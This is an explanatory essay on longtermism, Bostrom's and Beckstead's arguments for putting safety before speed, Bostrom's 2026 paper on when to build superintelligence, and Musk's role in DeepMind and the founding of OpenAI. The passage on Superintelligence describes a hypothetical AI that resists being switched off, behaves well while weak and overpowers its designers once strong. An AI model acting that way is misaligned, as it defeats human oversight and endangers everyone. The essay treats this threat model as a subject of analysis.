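# Longtermism, Elon Musk and the founding of AI companies

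## What longtermism claims

Longtermism is the view in moral philosophy that positively influencing the long-term future, meaning thousands or even millions of years, is a key moral priority of our time. The Scottish philosopher William MacAskill coined the word in 2017 (Steele, 2022, *'Longtermism'*), and for some years it circulated mainly among philosophers and people interested in effective charity. It reached the newspapers in August 2022, when MacAskill published *What We Owe the Future* and Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, endorsed the book.

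Four philosophers working at Oxford supplied most of the ideas. Nick Bostrom defined the term "existential risk" and listed badly programmed AI among the dangers. Toby Ord first worked on global poverty and later wrote *The Precipice*, about the risks that could end or ruin humanity's future. MacAskill named longtermism and wrote its best-known popular defence. Hilary Greaves and MacAskill wrote the main academic argument for its stronger form.

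### The three premises

The argument in the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Longtermism* depends on three premises: future people matter morally, there could be a great many of them, and people alive now can make the future better or worse.

Most people already accept, at least in small cases, that future people count. An electrician who wires a house so badly that it catches fire forty years later has harmed the ten-year-old asleep upstairs, even though she was not yet born when he did the job. Longtermists usually make the stronger claim that the date of an event makes no difference to how much it matters. In *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley (2021) describe a choice between sparing one person from torture in ten years and sparing two people in a hundred years. If nothing else depends on the choice, they think it clear that one should spare the two.

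This view conflicts with the "pure rate of time preference" that economists often apply, which gives a benefit less weight for each year it lies ahead, simply because it comes later. At 1.5% a year, a life in a hundred years' time counts for less than a quarter of a life today, and a life in a thousand years' time for about one three-millionth. Someone who accepts that rate can therefore agree that future people matter and still ignore everything beyond the next few centuries. Greaves and colleagues accept discounting money, since people expect to be richer later and an extra pound benefits a rich person less, but they deny that the same reasoning applies to joy and pain.

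Longtermists argue that most of the people who will ever live may not have been born yet, and that decisions made today should take them into account. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) notes that recorded history covers 5,000 years, while humanity has more than 200,000 years left if it lasts as long as a typical mammal species, and about a billion if it survives until the Earth stops being habitable. An entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, adds that most people will live in the future only if intelligent life from Earth does not die out early.

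The premise about influence is the hardest to defend, because the effects of so much of what people do fade over time. Greaves and MacAskill compare humanity with an imprudent teenager, whose choices about what to study, and how hard, matter far less for her enjoyment this year than for the decades that follow. But longtermists need effects that last much longer than a lifetime. Greaves and colleagues explain how some might by picturing a golf ball on a windy green. The wind rolls the ball back and forth, so a nudge now makes little difference to where it will lie in an hour, but if the ball drops into the hole, it stays there. They call this a persistent state. Human extinction is one, and a world in which very capable AI systems run human affairs according to the wrong goals could be another. On this account, longtermists can accept that most actions have unpredictable effects over centuries,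 as long as a few actions change the odds of ending up in a particular persistent state.

### Stronger claims, ordinary planning and effective altruism

In the post *'Longtermism'* (2019, revised 2021), MacAskill defines longtermism as the claim that influencing the long-term future is *a* key moral priority, and strong longtermism as the claim that it is *the* key one. Greaves and MacAskill state the strong view more fully as the claim that impact on the far future is the most important feature of our actions today. A finance minister who spends most of her budget on schools and hospitals and a little on guarding against engineered pandemics can be a longtermist, but a strong longtermist would want her to base the whole budget mainly on its effects on the far future.

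MacAskill's original definition, from October 2017, was the strong one. He weakened it because he expected much of the public, including politicians and business leaders, to find the modest claim attractive and the strong one hard to accept. He noted that environmentalists say protecting the environment is important without claiming that it always comes first. An endorsement of longtermism may therefore mean only that a person considers the far future one priority among several, which commits them to rather little.

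Longtermism concerns a more distant future than what people usually call long-term planning. Greaves and MacAskill remark that a pundit who takes the long view is talking about the next five or ten years. Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025) observe in *Essays on Longtermism* that people who call for long-term thinking about climate change or poverty usually have decades in mind, perhaps a century. A city that builds a sea wall to last until 2100 is doing this ordinary kind of planning. Greaves and MacAskill use "the far future" to mean the time starting about a hundred years from now.

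Effective altruism, which people often confuse with longtermism, is a movement that began around 2009 to 2011. Its members use evidence and reasoning to find the ways of helping that do the most good. Longtermism is one possible answer to the question of what does the most good. Someone who pays for insecticide-treated bednets, which save a life from malaria for around $4,000 by Greaves and MacAskill's figure, is a model effective altruist and need not have any opinion about the far future, while someone who believes that the far future matters more than anything else may never ask what their donations achieve.

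Still, the philosophy grew up inside the movement, mostly among people who had started by working on poverty. Ord's work on global health led him to create Giving What We Can. By the time Fitch interviewed him about *The Precipice*, its members had pledged over $1.5 billion to charities that the society considers highly effective. MacAskill, another of its founders, told Publishers Weekly (*Future People Count*, 2022) that he began by giving more than a tenth of his income to global-health charities and then co-founded 80,000 Hours, which advises students on careers that do good. He gradually became convinced that helping future generations, who have no say in present decisions, was among the best ways to do good. Someone who already thinks that a child's nationality has no bearing on the value of saving her can easily come to think the same about her date of birth. Before 2017, people who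 had made this move had no better label than "interested in x-risk reduction". By 2021 they had university posts. Cargill and John, who edited a collection of longtermist essays that year, list Greaves as director of Oxford's Global Priorities Institute and MacAskill as a senior research fellow there.

### Existential risk and extinction risk

The "x-risk" in that old label predates the movement and came from outside it. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Extinction risk is narrower and covers only outcomes in which no humans survive.

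A world dictatorship could be an existential catastrophe even if humanity survived under it, but only if the damage were permanent. Bostrom gives the example of a Nazi-style Reich that lasts a decade, which would be horrific but not an existential catastrophe, because humanity could eventually recover. If the regime never collapsed and nobody could ever again build anything better, it would belong in the same category as extinction. Greaves and MacAskill describe how advanced AI might make a dictatorship permanent. An AI police force could prevent rebellions, an AI army could rule out a coup, and the dictator could hand power before his death to an AI system that shares his goals. In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) lists unrecoverable dystopia, extinction and the unrecoverable collapse of civilisation as three ways in which humanity could lose its potential.

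The meaning of "existential catastrophe" depends heavily on the word "potential", and Greaves (2023) concedes in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that the notion is not completely clear. Bostrom meant the potential of humans to develop into "posthumans" with capacities well beyond present ones. His list of existential disasters therefore includes both a world government that permanently stops technological progress and a badly programmed superintelligence (an AI that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field) that destroys humankind. So a person who adopts his definition has reason to fear both advanced AI and a world that never builds it.

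### Expected value and people who are never born

Longtermists often have to compare a small chance of something enormous with a sure thing. They do this using expected value, which is calculated by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. Greaves and colleagues give the example of a lottery ticket with a 1% chance of winning £300. Its expected value is 0.01 × £300, or £3, so by this measure it is worth buying at £2 but not at £5. The same method applies to lives. If one rescue plan is certain to save five people, and another has a 1% chance of saving a thousand and a 99% chance of saving nobody, the second has an expected value of ten lives. Someone who goes by expected value will choose the second plan, knowing that it will very probably save nobody.

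Counting everyone who might live in the future produces very large numbers. Greaves and colleagues assume only a 0.1% chance that humanity survives the billion years until the Earth becomes uninhabitable, with ten billion people living in each century. A billion years is ten million centuries, so survival would mean 10<sup>17</sup> people, and a 0.1% chance of that gives an expected 100 trillion. They then borrow an estimate that a $20 billion system for deflecting asteroids would halve this century's risk of an extinction-level impact, from one in a million to one in two million. That reduction of one in two million would save an expected 50 million lives at $400 each, a tenth of the cost of saving a life with bednets.

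But almost all of those 50 million are people who would never be born if an asteroid struck, not people it would kill. Whether anyone can "save" them depends on whether it is a loss if happy people are never born, which philosophers still debate.

Total utilitarians hold that the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of well-being. On this view, a couple who decide against having a child who would have been happy make the outcome worse, other things equal. People with a person-affecting view disagree, because they think an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone, and a child who never exists cannot miss out on anything. Greaves and colleagues describe this view as caring about "making lives good but not about making good lives".

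The disagreement may seem academic when it concerns one couple, but it greatly changes how large a loss extinction would be. The total utilitarian counts the deaths of everyone alive and adds the much larger loss of all the happy lives that would have followed. On the person-affecting view, only the deaths count. Eight billion deaths would still be the worst event in history, but not trillions of times worse than other disasters.

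In an essay for general readers, MacAskill asks them to imagine living every future life themselves, and then to consider how careful they would want people today to be with dangerous new technologies. This thought experiment makes the interests of future people vivid, but it assumes that people who are never born lose something, because a reader who imagines living all those lives will naturally see extinction as her own early death. A person-affecting theorist would object that people who are never born do not exist to suffer a loss.

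Some form of longtermism can survive that objection. Greaves and colleagues argue that people with person-affecting views should be strong longtermists anyway, since AI with the wrong goals, or a permanently hotter planet, would worsen the lives of whoever exists. This reply works only on a fairly relaxed version of the person-affecting view. A policy big enough to change the climate also changes who meets whom, and therefore who is born, so hardly anyone in the hotter world is worse off than they would otherwise have been.

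### From the philosophy to the companies

Longtermism could be connected with the AI industry through a person who endorses it, worries about what advanced AI may do, and founds or funds a company that builds it. But a person can do any one of these without the others. A longtermist may care mostly about pandemics, and a person with no interest in the distant future may fear that AI will kill his children. Either of them could oppose founding another AI company.

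Greaves and MacAskill name Musk, Sam Altman and Bill Gates among the people concerned about superintelligent AI, citing statements from 2014 and 2015, before MacAskill had coined the word "longtermism". Musk and Altman were among the founders of OpenAI, the company that later made ChatGPT, in December 2015, also before the word existed. Musk endorsed MacAskill's book almost seven years after that. Longtermist arguments could still have influenced both men before the term existed, because Bostrom had been publishing on existential risk, and on badly programmed superintelligence in particular, since the early 2000s.

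## Bostrom's argument for safety over speed, 2003 to 2013

Long before the term "longtermism" was in use, the Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes in *Reasons and Persons* (1984): peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He took each to be worse than the one before and asked which difference was greater. He expected most people to choose the difference between peace and the 99% war, which accounts for nearly all the deaths. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was "very much greater", because Earth would remain habitable for another billion years and the death of the last 1% would also prevent almost all of civilised history.

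Parfit seems to have been right about most people. The Psychologist describes an experiment in which researchers put versions of his question to 1,251 members of the British public, replacing his war that kills 99% of people with a catastrophe that kills 80%. Fewer than a quarter of those given the plain version thought the step from that catastrophe to extinction was the bigger one.

Parfit also pointed out that people could share his view for different reasons. A utilitarian would regret the lost happiness, while someone who cares little about total happiness might regret losing the science, art and moral progress of later centuries. Bostrom started from the utilitarian reason and estimated the size of the loss.

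### How many lives a second of delay costs

Most of the energy that stars give off goes to waste. In *Astronomical Waste*, a short paper that Musk reportedly shared online many years later, Bostrom (2003) observed that an advanced civilisation could use this energy to support people living happy lives. Every year that passes before humanity settles other star systems therefore means losing the lives that those stars could have supported in that year.

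To estimate the loss, he considered only the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, and assumed it contained about 10<sup>13</sup> stars. A civilisation with advanced nanotechnology might build a planet-sized computer around each star, capable of 10<sup>42</sup> operations per second. A human brain performs perhaps 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second or fewer, so the computer around one star could run about 10<sup>25</sup> simulated human minds, and those across the whole supercluster about 10<sup>38</sup>. If each mind lives for a century, a century's delay means 10<sup>38</sup> fewer lives. A century has roughly three billion seconds, so the loss is about 10<sup>29</sup> lives per second.

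Bostrom also offers a lower estimate for readers who doubt that a computer program could be a person. It assumes that ten billion biological humans could live around an average star. The supercluster would then hold 10<sup>23</sup> people at a time, and each second of delay would mean the loss of more than 10<sup>13</sup> (ten trillion) lives, over a thousand times the number of people alive today.

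Bostrom thought utilitarians would be wrong to conclude from these figures that speed should come first, though he granted that they seem to have reason to develop technology with "the greatest possible urgency". Even on the lower estimate, an invention that brought settlement forward by one second would make ten trillion lives possible, far more than any malaria charity could save. Accelerationists today also stress what is lost through delay.

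### Why a delay of millions of years could be worth it

The calculation so far assumes that humanity will eventually settle the stars and that only the date is uncertain. But an existential catastrophe would prevent settlement or leave it badly diminished. Galaxies last for billions of years, and people can realistically change the date of settlement only by years or decades. A small change in the chance of settlement therefore matters much more than a change in its date.

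Suppose that a settled future would last a billion years and that humanity has a 50% chance of reaching it. The expected length of that future is 500 million years. A precaution that raises the chance to 51% adds ten million years to the expected length. If the precaution also delays settlement by ten million years, the delay subtracts only 5.1 million, because the lost years count only if humanity survives, which has a 51% chance. The precaution is therefore still worth taking, and would be for any delay up to almost 20 million years. Bostrom puts the value of one percentage point at "over 10 million years", and a longer future would raise the figure.

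Whether a second of settled future contains 10<sup>29</sup> lives or 10<sup>13</sup>, this number multiplies both the gain from safety and the cost of delay, so it cancels out when the two are compared. A sceptic who rejects simulated minds, or who finds Bostrom's stars and computers fanciful, therefore still has to answer the argument for safety over speed. The size of the number does matter when a utilitarian compares safety or speed with another goal, such as curing blindness.

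Delays on a human scale need an even smaller reduction in risk to justify them. With a billion years at stake and a 50% chance of survival, a ten-year pause is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by one part in 200 million. Bostrom concludes that for standard utilitarians, reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four".

But a delay that doesn't reduce the risk is a loss with no benefit. The reduction also has to last. If humanity avoids one catastrophe but succumbs to another a century later, the precaution has added only a century, and the calculation based on a billion years no longer applies. The argument also doesn't establish which actions reduce risk. Two people could accept it fully, and one might campaign to slow AI research while the other starts an AI company, hoping to build the technology more carefully than its rivals.

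### If only existing people count

In the last part of the paper, Bostrom considers what follows for utilitarians who hold a person-affecting view and so do not count those possible lives as a loss.

Bostrom first assumes that nobody now alive will live to see other stars settled. Extinction would then shorten the lives of the six billion people alive when he was writing by about 40 years each. He calls this a large disaster, but one in the same "big ballpark" as world poverty, hunger and disease. He argues that a person-affecting utilitarian should take existential risk very seriously but not ignore other problems, and might do more good by working on malaria if her talents suit that work.

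He then drops the assumption. Advances in medicine might halt ageing, or machines might bring about very rapid progress, within the lifetime of people already born. He argues that forecasts of technology have such a poor record that it would be overconfident to put the chance below 1%. Extra money does little for someone who is already comfortable (Bill Gates does not seem vastly happier than people of modest means), but future technology might turn resources into much longer lives and greater mental powers. Even a 1% chance of living for billions of years could then outweigh most of what a person can expect from an ordinary life.

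On these assumptions speed matters again, because people who die of old age next year will miss the benefits even if humanity survives to enjoy them. A total utilitarian should always choose safety over speed when they conflict, but someone who counts only existing people has to weigh the danger of a catastrophe against the deaths that will happen during the delay.

The choice between these views can reverse the decision. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026), which returns to this problem, puts deaths worldwide at about 170,000 a day, or some 620 million in a decade. A hypothetical technology would save all of those people but might also wipe out humanity, and waiting ten years would lower that risk by a tenth of a percentage point. For the eight billion people now alive, the extra safety would save an expected eight million lives, far fewer than the 620 million who would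 die during the wait. Someone who counts only people now alive would therefore not wait. A total utilitarian would also count the billion years of future history. A tenth of a percentage point of that is a million years, so she would wait. The two agree on every fact about the technology and disagree only about whether people who never exist have lost anything.

Consequentialists are on both sides of this dispute. In *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition*, Roberts (2025) describes herself as a kind of maximising consequentialist, but she too sees no loss, other things equal, in a child who is never born.

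### The assumptions behind the calculation

Bostrom's case for putting safety before speed holds without simulated minds, and it would hold even if humanity could never leave the Solar System. Parfit's argument relied only on the billion years for which the Earth will be habitable, and one percent of those is again ten million. But the loss that Bostrom attributes to delay would disappear, because humans could never have used other stars. He also admits in a footnote that other civilisations may settle parts of the universe before humans arrive, and that this is more likely the larger the region considered. If they would fill those regions with happy lives, the loss from human delay would be smaller than his figures suggest.

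Whether value simply adds up is harder to settle. In the calculation, a trillion happy lives are a thousand times better than a billion. Parfit was horrified by the prospect of extinction, but he also saw a problem with adding value this way. If extra lives always add value, then for any population of ten billion people with wonderful lives, some much larger population whose lives are barely worth living would be better. He called this the Repugnant Conclusion. He looked for a theory of beneficence that would avoid it and several related problems, but reported that he had not found one.

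Bostrom's argument does not require the value of lives to be strictly additive. He allows that some of what matters, such as diversity, may grow more slowly as the population rises, provided that a significant part of value keeps growing with the population. But someone who thinks that the value of additional lives has a ceiling, and that humanity is already close to it, could reject the argument altogether.

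Bostrom also assumes that future lives would be worth living. He regards this as a weak assumption, since most people think their own lives are worth living and a civilisation that can cross space could presumably provide decent conditions. Crisp (2021), in *Would extinction be so bad?*, doubts that the matter is so clear, given how much suffering the Earth already contains. This doubt is a particular problem for people who accept what Mogensen, in *What does the future ask of us?*, calls the Axiological Asymmetry. On this view, an additional happy person makes the world neither better nor worse, while an additional miserable person makes it worse. If even a tiny proportion of those 10<sup>38</sup> lives were miserable, then for them settling the stars would do enormous harm, which the happy lives would not offset.

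The choice of discount rate may matter most. Bostrom says his argument holds under some discounting of the future, but it fails under more than a little of the kind that economists often use. At a pure discount rate of 1.5% a year and even odds of survival, one percentage point of safety is worth a delay of about sixteen months, compared with almost 20 million years without discounting. Anyone who discounts at even this modest rate has little reason to accept long delays for small reductions in risk.

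### How Beckstead and Bostrom broadened the case

Ten years after *Astronomical Waste*, Nick Beckstead, a doctoral student at Rutgers University, tried to show that one can reach a similar conclusion without being a strict utilitarian. In *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013), he argued that what matters most, from a global perspective, is doing what is best for the general course of humanity's development over "millions, billions, and trillions of years".

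Beckstead belonged to the same small circle as the Oxford philosophers. He thanks MacAskill for reading every chapter and Bostrom for early feedback, and Ord and Parfit also commented on his work. According to Muehlhauser (2013), in *Nick Beckstead on the Importance of the Far Future*, he had been research director of Giving What We Can, was a trustee of the Centre for Effective Altruism, and had just joined Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed.

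Beckstead asks the reader to divide the future into periods, such as centuries, and to judge how well each one goes. A century in which people lead good lives is better than an empty one. A century's value does not depend on when it occurs or on what happens in other centuries. An uncertain outcome is worth its expected value. None of this requires a utilitarian account of what makes a century go well, so a person who cares about justice or art can count those too.

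Beckstead uses an imaginary case to argue for treating centuries separately. World leaders decide that a system for deflecting asteroids is worth building for the sake of future generations. Scientists then discover that another people planted life on Earth, and that a great many of them once had excellent lives in a region of spacetime nobody can now reach. The leaders conclude that protecting the Earth matters less because so much good has already happened. Beckstead thinks this conclusion is absurd, but a view on which extra lives count for less the more there have been may lead to it.

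He estimates at least a 1% chance that humanity lasts a billion years and, if it does, at least a 1% chance that it lasts 100 trillion. Together, these give an expected future of ten billion years. Reducing the risk of extinction by one in a million would add 10,000 expected years, or a hundred centuries, which he considers at least a hundred times better than making the present century go twice as well. By contrast, the time anyone could save by speeding up progress is "probably measured in decades at best".

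Nearly all of that value comes from the 1-in-10,000 chance of lasting 100 trillion years. Without it, Beckstead's minimum figures leave an expected future of ten million years, and the same reduction in risk adds only ten years. Doubling the value of the present century would then be ten times as valuable as that reduction. Beckstead knew that relying on remote chances was a problem and devoted two chapters to it. The simplest principles that support his thesis also imply what he calls fanaticism, the view that any chance of an infinitely good outcome, however tiny, beats any chance of a finite one. He found no solution, and wrote that he did not have great confidence in his main thesis.

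Beckstead differs from Bostrom mainly on what people should do. Avoiding catastrophe is one way to improve the long future, but a society that teaches its children slightly better values might also make every later century slightly better. Beckstead calls such lasting shifts "trajectory changes". He suggests that the writing of the US Constitution may have been one, because a different group of men could easily have written a different document, and the Constitution is hard to amend. A permanent improvement of one part in a thousand would be worth far less than preventing extinction, but it might be much easier to achieve. Beckstead later presented this as an adjustment to the astronomical waste argument, while calling that argument's assumptions "admittedly debatable".

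Bostrom broadened his case in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), which Beckstead quotes from a 2012 version. He had addressed his earlier conclusion chiefly to utilitarians, but now addressed anyone who acts "out of an impersonal concern for humankind as a whole". He also reworded his definition of existential risk to refer to humanity's potential for *desirable* development, and offered a rule of thumb called "maxipok", which is to maximise the probability of an OK outcome, meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. Beckstead objects that this rule ignores smaller improvements that might last just as long.

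Greaves and MacAskill later cited Bostrom's 2003 paper and Beckstead's dissertation as precedents for strong longtermism. They say Bostrom argued from total utilitarianism and Beckstead from somewhat broader assumptions.

### Bostrom's 2026 paper on timing

Bostrom returned to the choice between speed and safety in a working paper early in 2026, after AI companies had made it a practical question. The paper, on the timing of superintelligence, considers only the interests of people already alive. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in his newsletter (Clark (2026), in *Import AI 445*) that Bostrom thought superintelligence was worth pursuing for the sake of human health, even at some risk to the species.

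Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who must decide whether to have a dangerous operation. He supposes that people now have an average of 40 years left, and that superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, raising the average to about 1,400. If launching it carries a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, life expectancy rises as long as (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any risk below about 97%.

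Few people would accept such odds if they could wait for better ones, and so he also asks how long to wait. If safety research lowers the initial risk *p* at a continuous rate *r*, the best delay in his simplest model is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[ *p*(*m*<sub>0</sub> + *r*) / (*m*<sub>0</sub> − *m*<sub>1</sub>) ],

where *m*<sub>0</sub> is the yearly chance of dying without superintelligence (1 in 40) and *m*<sub>1</sub> the chance with it (1 in 1,400). If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best delay is zero. Suppose research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. With an initial risk of 5%, the formula recommends launching immediately. At 20% it recommends waiting about eight months, and at 50% a little over nine years, by which time the chance of killing everyone would still be about 19%.

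Bostrom's 2003 reasoning gives a very different answer. If a billion-year future is at stake, with the same 50% starting risk and rate of progress as before, a total utilitarian would wait about 170 years, until the risk had fallen to roughly one in a hundred million. If there were also a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of something else destroying humanity, she would wait only about 38 years and accept a risk of just under 1%. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) was surprised at how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and added that people concerned with their own survival should accept even more.

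Bostrom's more elaborate models allow for discounting, aversion to risk and safety tests. In several of them, the best course is to reach the necessary capability quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment, because researchers can learn most about safety once they have the actual system to study. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He also lists many ways a pause could backfire, for instance by moving the work into secret military programmes, and says that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

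Bostrom notes that the probability of doom can also stand for the expected fraction of humanity that dies. The life-expectancy rule would therefore approve a launch that was certain to kill 96 people in every 100, as long as the other four gained 1,400 years each. Many people will find this hard to accept. Anyone who rejects it has reason to doubt that average life expectancy is the right thing to maximise, even if they care only about people now alive.

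In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom reads the paper as an argument for accelerationism, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. This reading fits the paper's advice to reach the capability quickly better than its advice to pause afterwards.

Bostrom has not withdrawn his earlier argument. A footnote in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* cites his 2003 paper for the result that even very long delays can be best from an impersonal point of view. The 2003 paper had also said, as a qualification, that concern for existing people favours speed. *Optimal Timing* treats that qualification at full length and leaves out the impersonal side. In a note above the forum version, Bostrom explains that he had planned to include the impersonal side but set it aside for length, and that the work "might never get done". A reply in the discussion, apparently his, treats the person-affecting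 view as one possible component of a more plausible and more complex ethics. He does not say how much weight he would now give that view against the billions of years on which his 2003 argument rested.

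## Musk's fear of AI and the founding of OpenAI, 2010 to 2015

Bostrom wrote his early papers on existential risk for other philosophers. According to his biographer, Musk learned to worry about superintelligence from Demis Hassabis. Hassabis had founded DeepMind in London in 2010 with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, aiming to build a general-purpose AI that could learn almost any task.

### The early money in DeepMind

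Hassabis has called Peter Thiel, who founded PayPal with Musk, DeepMind's first "major" investor. Google bought the company in January 2014 for a reported $600 million, and Pulse Nigeria's *Peter Thiel's fund owned more shares than DeepMind's cofounders* lists the shareholders at the time. Thiel's investment firm, Founders Fund, had about 27%. DeepMind's three founders together had 31%, including Hassabis's 21%. Musk's trust had about 3%. Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn invested through a fund that joined in the second and third rounds and ended up with about 1%.

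Hassabis recalled that Thiel had never invested outside the United States and wanted DeepMind to move to Silicon Valley, because he doubted that anyone could build a big technology company elsewhere. That is an ordinary worry for an investor, and Thiel's large stake is not evidence that he feared AI.

Musk's reason was different, at least according to *The control key* (2023), a *Time* article by his biographer, Walter Isaacson. Hassabis told Musk that machines might become superintelligent and decide to dispose of humanity. Musk sat silent for almost a minute, decided that Hassabis might be right, and put $5 million into DeepMind to monitor its work. He can't have had much say in that work, since the founders always held a majority on the board. The investment also made sense financially, since Musk's shares would have been worth about $18 million at the reported sale price.

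A few weeks after the conversation with Hassabis, Musk described DeepMind to his old friend Larry Page, the co-founder of Google. Google, which Musk would soon want to counter, later bought DeepMind. Musk may have helped bring DeepMind to Google's attention, but it is unclear whether his description influenced the purchase.

### Bostrom's book and Musk's warnings

Tallinn invested in AI and also paid for research on its dangers. In 2012 he founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge with the philosopher Huw Price and the astronomer Martin Rees. In 2014 he and the MIT physicist Max Tegmark helped found the Future of Life Institute in the Boston area. Bostrom's institute at Oxford was older than both.

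In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argues that once machines match people at designing AI, they could improve themselves and soon far exceed human abilities. A system can be very good at pursuing almost any goal, even a trivial one such as making paperclips, so greater intelligence would not give a machine humane goals. Almost any goal also gives a capable machine reason to gather resources and to stop people from switching it off. If its designers specified the goal slightly wrong, the machine might behave well while weak and overpower them once strong. Nobody could then correct the mistake, so Bostrom concludes that people must learn to control such a system before anyone builds one.

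The book estimates how many lives the reachable universe could support, much as *Astronomical Waste* does, but its warning does not depend on that estimate. A machine that overpowered humanity could kill everyone now alive, and that might happen fairly soon. Pueyo (2018), in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, cites a survey from 2012 and 2013 in which the median AI expert gave a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2022 and a 50% chance by 2040. Given those probabilities, a middle-aged reader had reason to worry about his own life and his children's.

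Pueyo objects that Bostrom and others treated the danger as a technical problem of programming the right goals, and hardly asked about the economic and political system in which companies would build the machines. OpenAI's founders did ask who would own the machines, but they worried more about Google than about capitalism.

In early August 2014, Musk recommended *Superintelligence* on Twitter and said AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In a talk at MIT that October, he said, "With artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon" (Afifi-Sabet, 2026). In January 2015 he pledged $10 million to the Future of Life Institute for research on keeping AI beneficial. This gift is better evidence of real worry than his DeepMind shares, because it gave him no stake in any company.

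Musk also told a court that he met President Barack Obama in 2015 to explain his fears about AI, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, asked whether anyone but Musk had ever claimed that the meeting was about AI safety.

Musk must have bought his DeepMind shares before Google acquired the company in January 2014, and Bostrom's *Superintelligence* did not come out until that summer. If Isaacson is right about why Musk invested, the book strengthened a fear of AI that Musk already had.

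### The quarrel with Larry Page

Musk gave that testimony in Oakland, California, in April 2026, in a lawsuit accusing Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, two of OpenAI's other founders, of betraying its charitable purpose. He told the jury that OpenAI existed because Page had called him a "speciesist", someone who favours humans over digital life-forms. Courthouse News reported that he spoke in a monotone for most of the day and was most animated when he described his conversations with Page.

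Accounts of the quarrel differ on when it happened and what Page said. Isaacson places it at Musk's birthday party in Napa Valley in 2013. Musk argued that AI systems without safeguards might replace humans entirely, and Page asked why it would matter if machines surpassed people in intelligence. According to DP Tribune's report on Isaacson's biography, Musk replied that human consciousness was a precious flicker of light in the universe. Business Insider, following The New York Times, places the quarrel two years later, at a three-day celebration of Musk's 44th birthday, and reports that Page predicted humans would eventually merge with machines.

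In court, Musk attributed a much harsher view to Page. In testimony quoted at length by The Indian Express, he said he had asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and Page had answered that this would be fine as long as artificial intelligence survived. A person can wonder why it matters whether machines become cleverer than people without being content for them to kill everyone. The claim that Page went that far rests on Musk's recollection more than ten years later. *Takeaways from day 1 of the Elon Musk and Sam Altman trial* (Gold, Delouya and Maruf) says CNN asked Google for comment, but reports no answer.

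The date matters because Musk treats the insult as the cause of OpenAI. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* that Musk testified to a meeting with Page in 2015. But Altman proposed the laboratory to Musk by email on 25 May of that year, about a month before Musk's 44th birthday on 28 June. If Page insulted Musk at that birthday party, he probably did so after Altman's proposal. If the insult came in 2013, Musk waited two years before acting on it.

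Musk's story could still be roughly right. Isaacson describes many late-night conversations at Page's house in which Musk raised the dangers of AI and Page dismissed them. Musk may have condensed years of disagreement into one scene. The friendship seems to have continued after the argument, since Musk testified that Page stopped speaking to him after he recruited Ilya Sutskever, a leading researcher, from Google to OpenAI. Fortune still included the pair in a 2016 list of business leaders who were close friends (Thier, 2023).

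### Altman's proposal and the nonprofit

Altman was then running Y Combinator, a firm that invests in start-ups. His first message appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a collection of emails made public through the lawsuit and OpenAI's response to it. Altman wrote that he thought almost certainly no one could stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he would rather someone other than Google did it first. He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through some kind of nonprofit. Musk replied two hours later that it was probably worth a conversation.

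A month later Altman sent a fuller plan. The laboratory would try to create the first general AI, a system that could do nearly any intellectual task a person can, and use it for "individual empowerment". A future in which many people had such power seemed safest to him. Safety would be "a first-class requirement". Five people would govern the foundation: Altman, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and a major donor to effective altruist causes. The five would decide how to use the technology for the good of the world when the answer was not obvious. Musk replied, "Agree on all".

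Altman's argument assumes that a careful newcomer would make the outcome safer, but a newcomer also gives the leader a reason to hurry. Suppose that Google working alone would have a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a more careful rival would have a 10% chance. If each were equally likely to finish first, the overall risk would fall to 15%. But if competition made both rush, and raised their risks to 28% and 18%, the overall risk would be 23%, which is higher than with Google alone.

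OpenAI's founders felt they were in a race with DeepMind. On the day OpenAI was announced, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make its recruits very large counteroffers, and he proposed raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that OpenAI would either hire the best people or "get whipped". He thought the chance of DeepMind creating what he called a deep mind would probably pass 10% within two or three years. The median expert in the survey Pueyo cites did not expect the chance of human-level AI to reach 10% until 2022.

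Musk testified that he wanted the opposite of Google, by which he meant an open-source nonprofit. The court also saw OpenAI's founding charter, which Mint reports promised open-source technology for the public benefit and ruled out private gain. But when Altman described the planned nonprofit in November 2015, Musk wrote that the structure "doesn't seem optimal" and that an ordinary company with a parallel nonprofit would probably be better. He worried most that paying staff a nonprofit salary plus Y Combinator shares would muddle their incentives. He accepted the nonprofit and may have come to believe in it, but he did not insist on it from the start.

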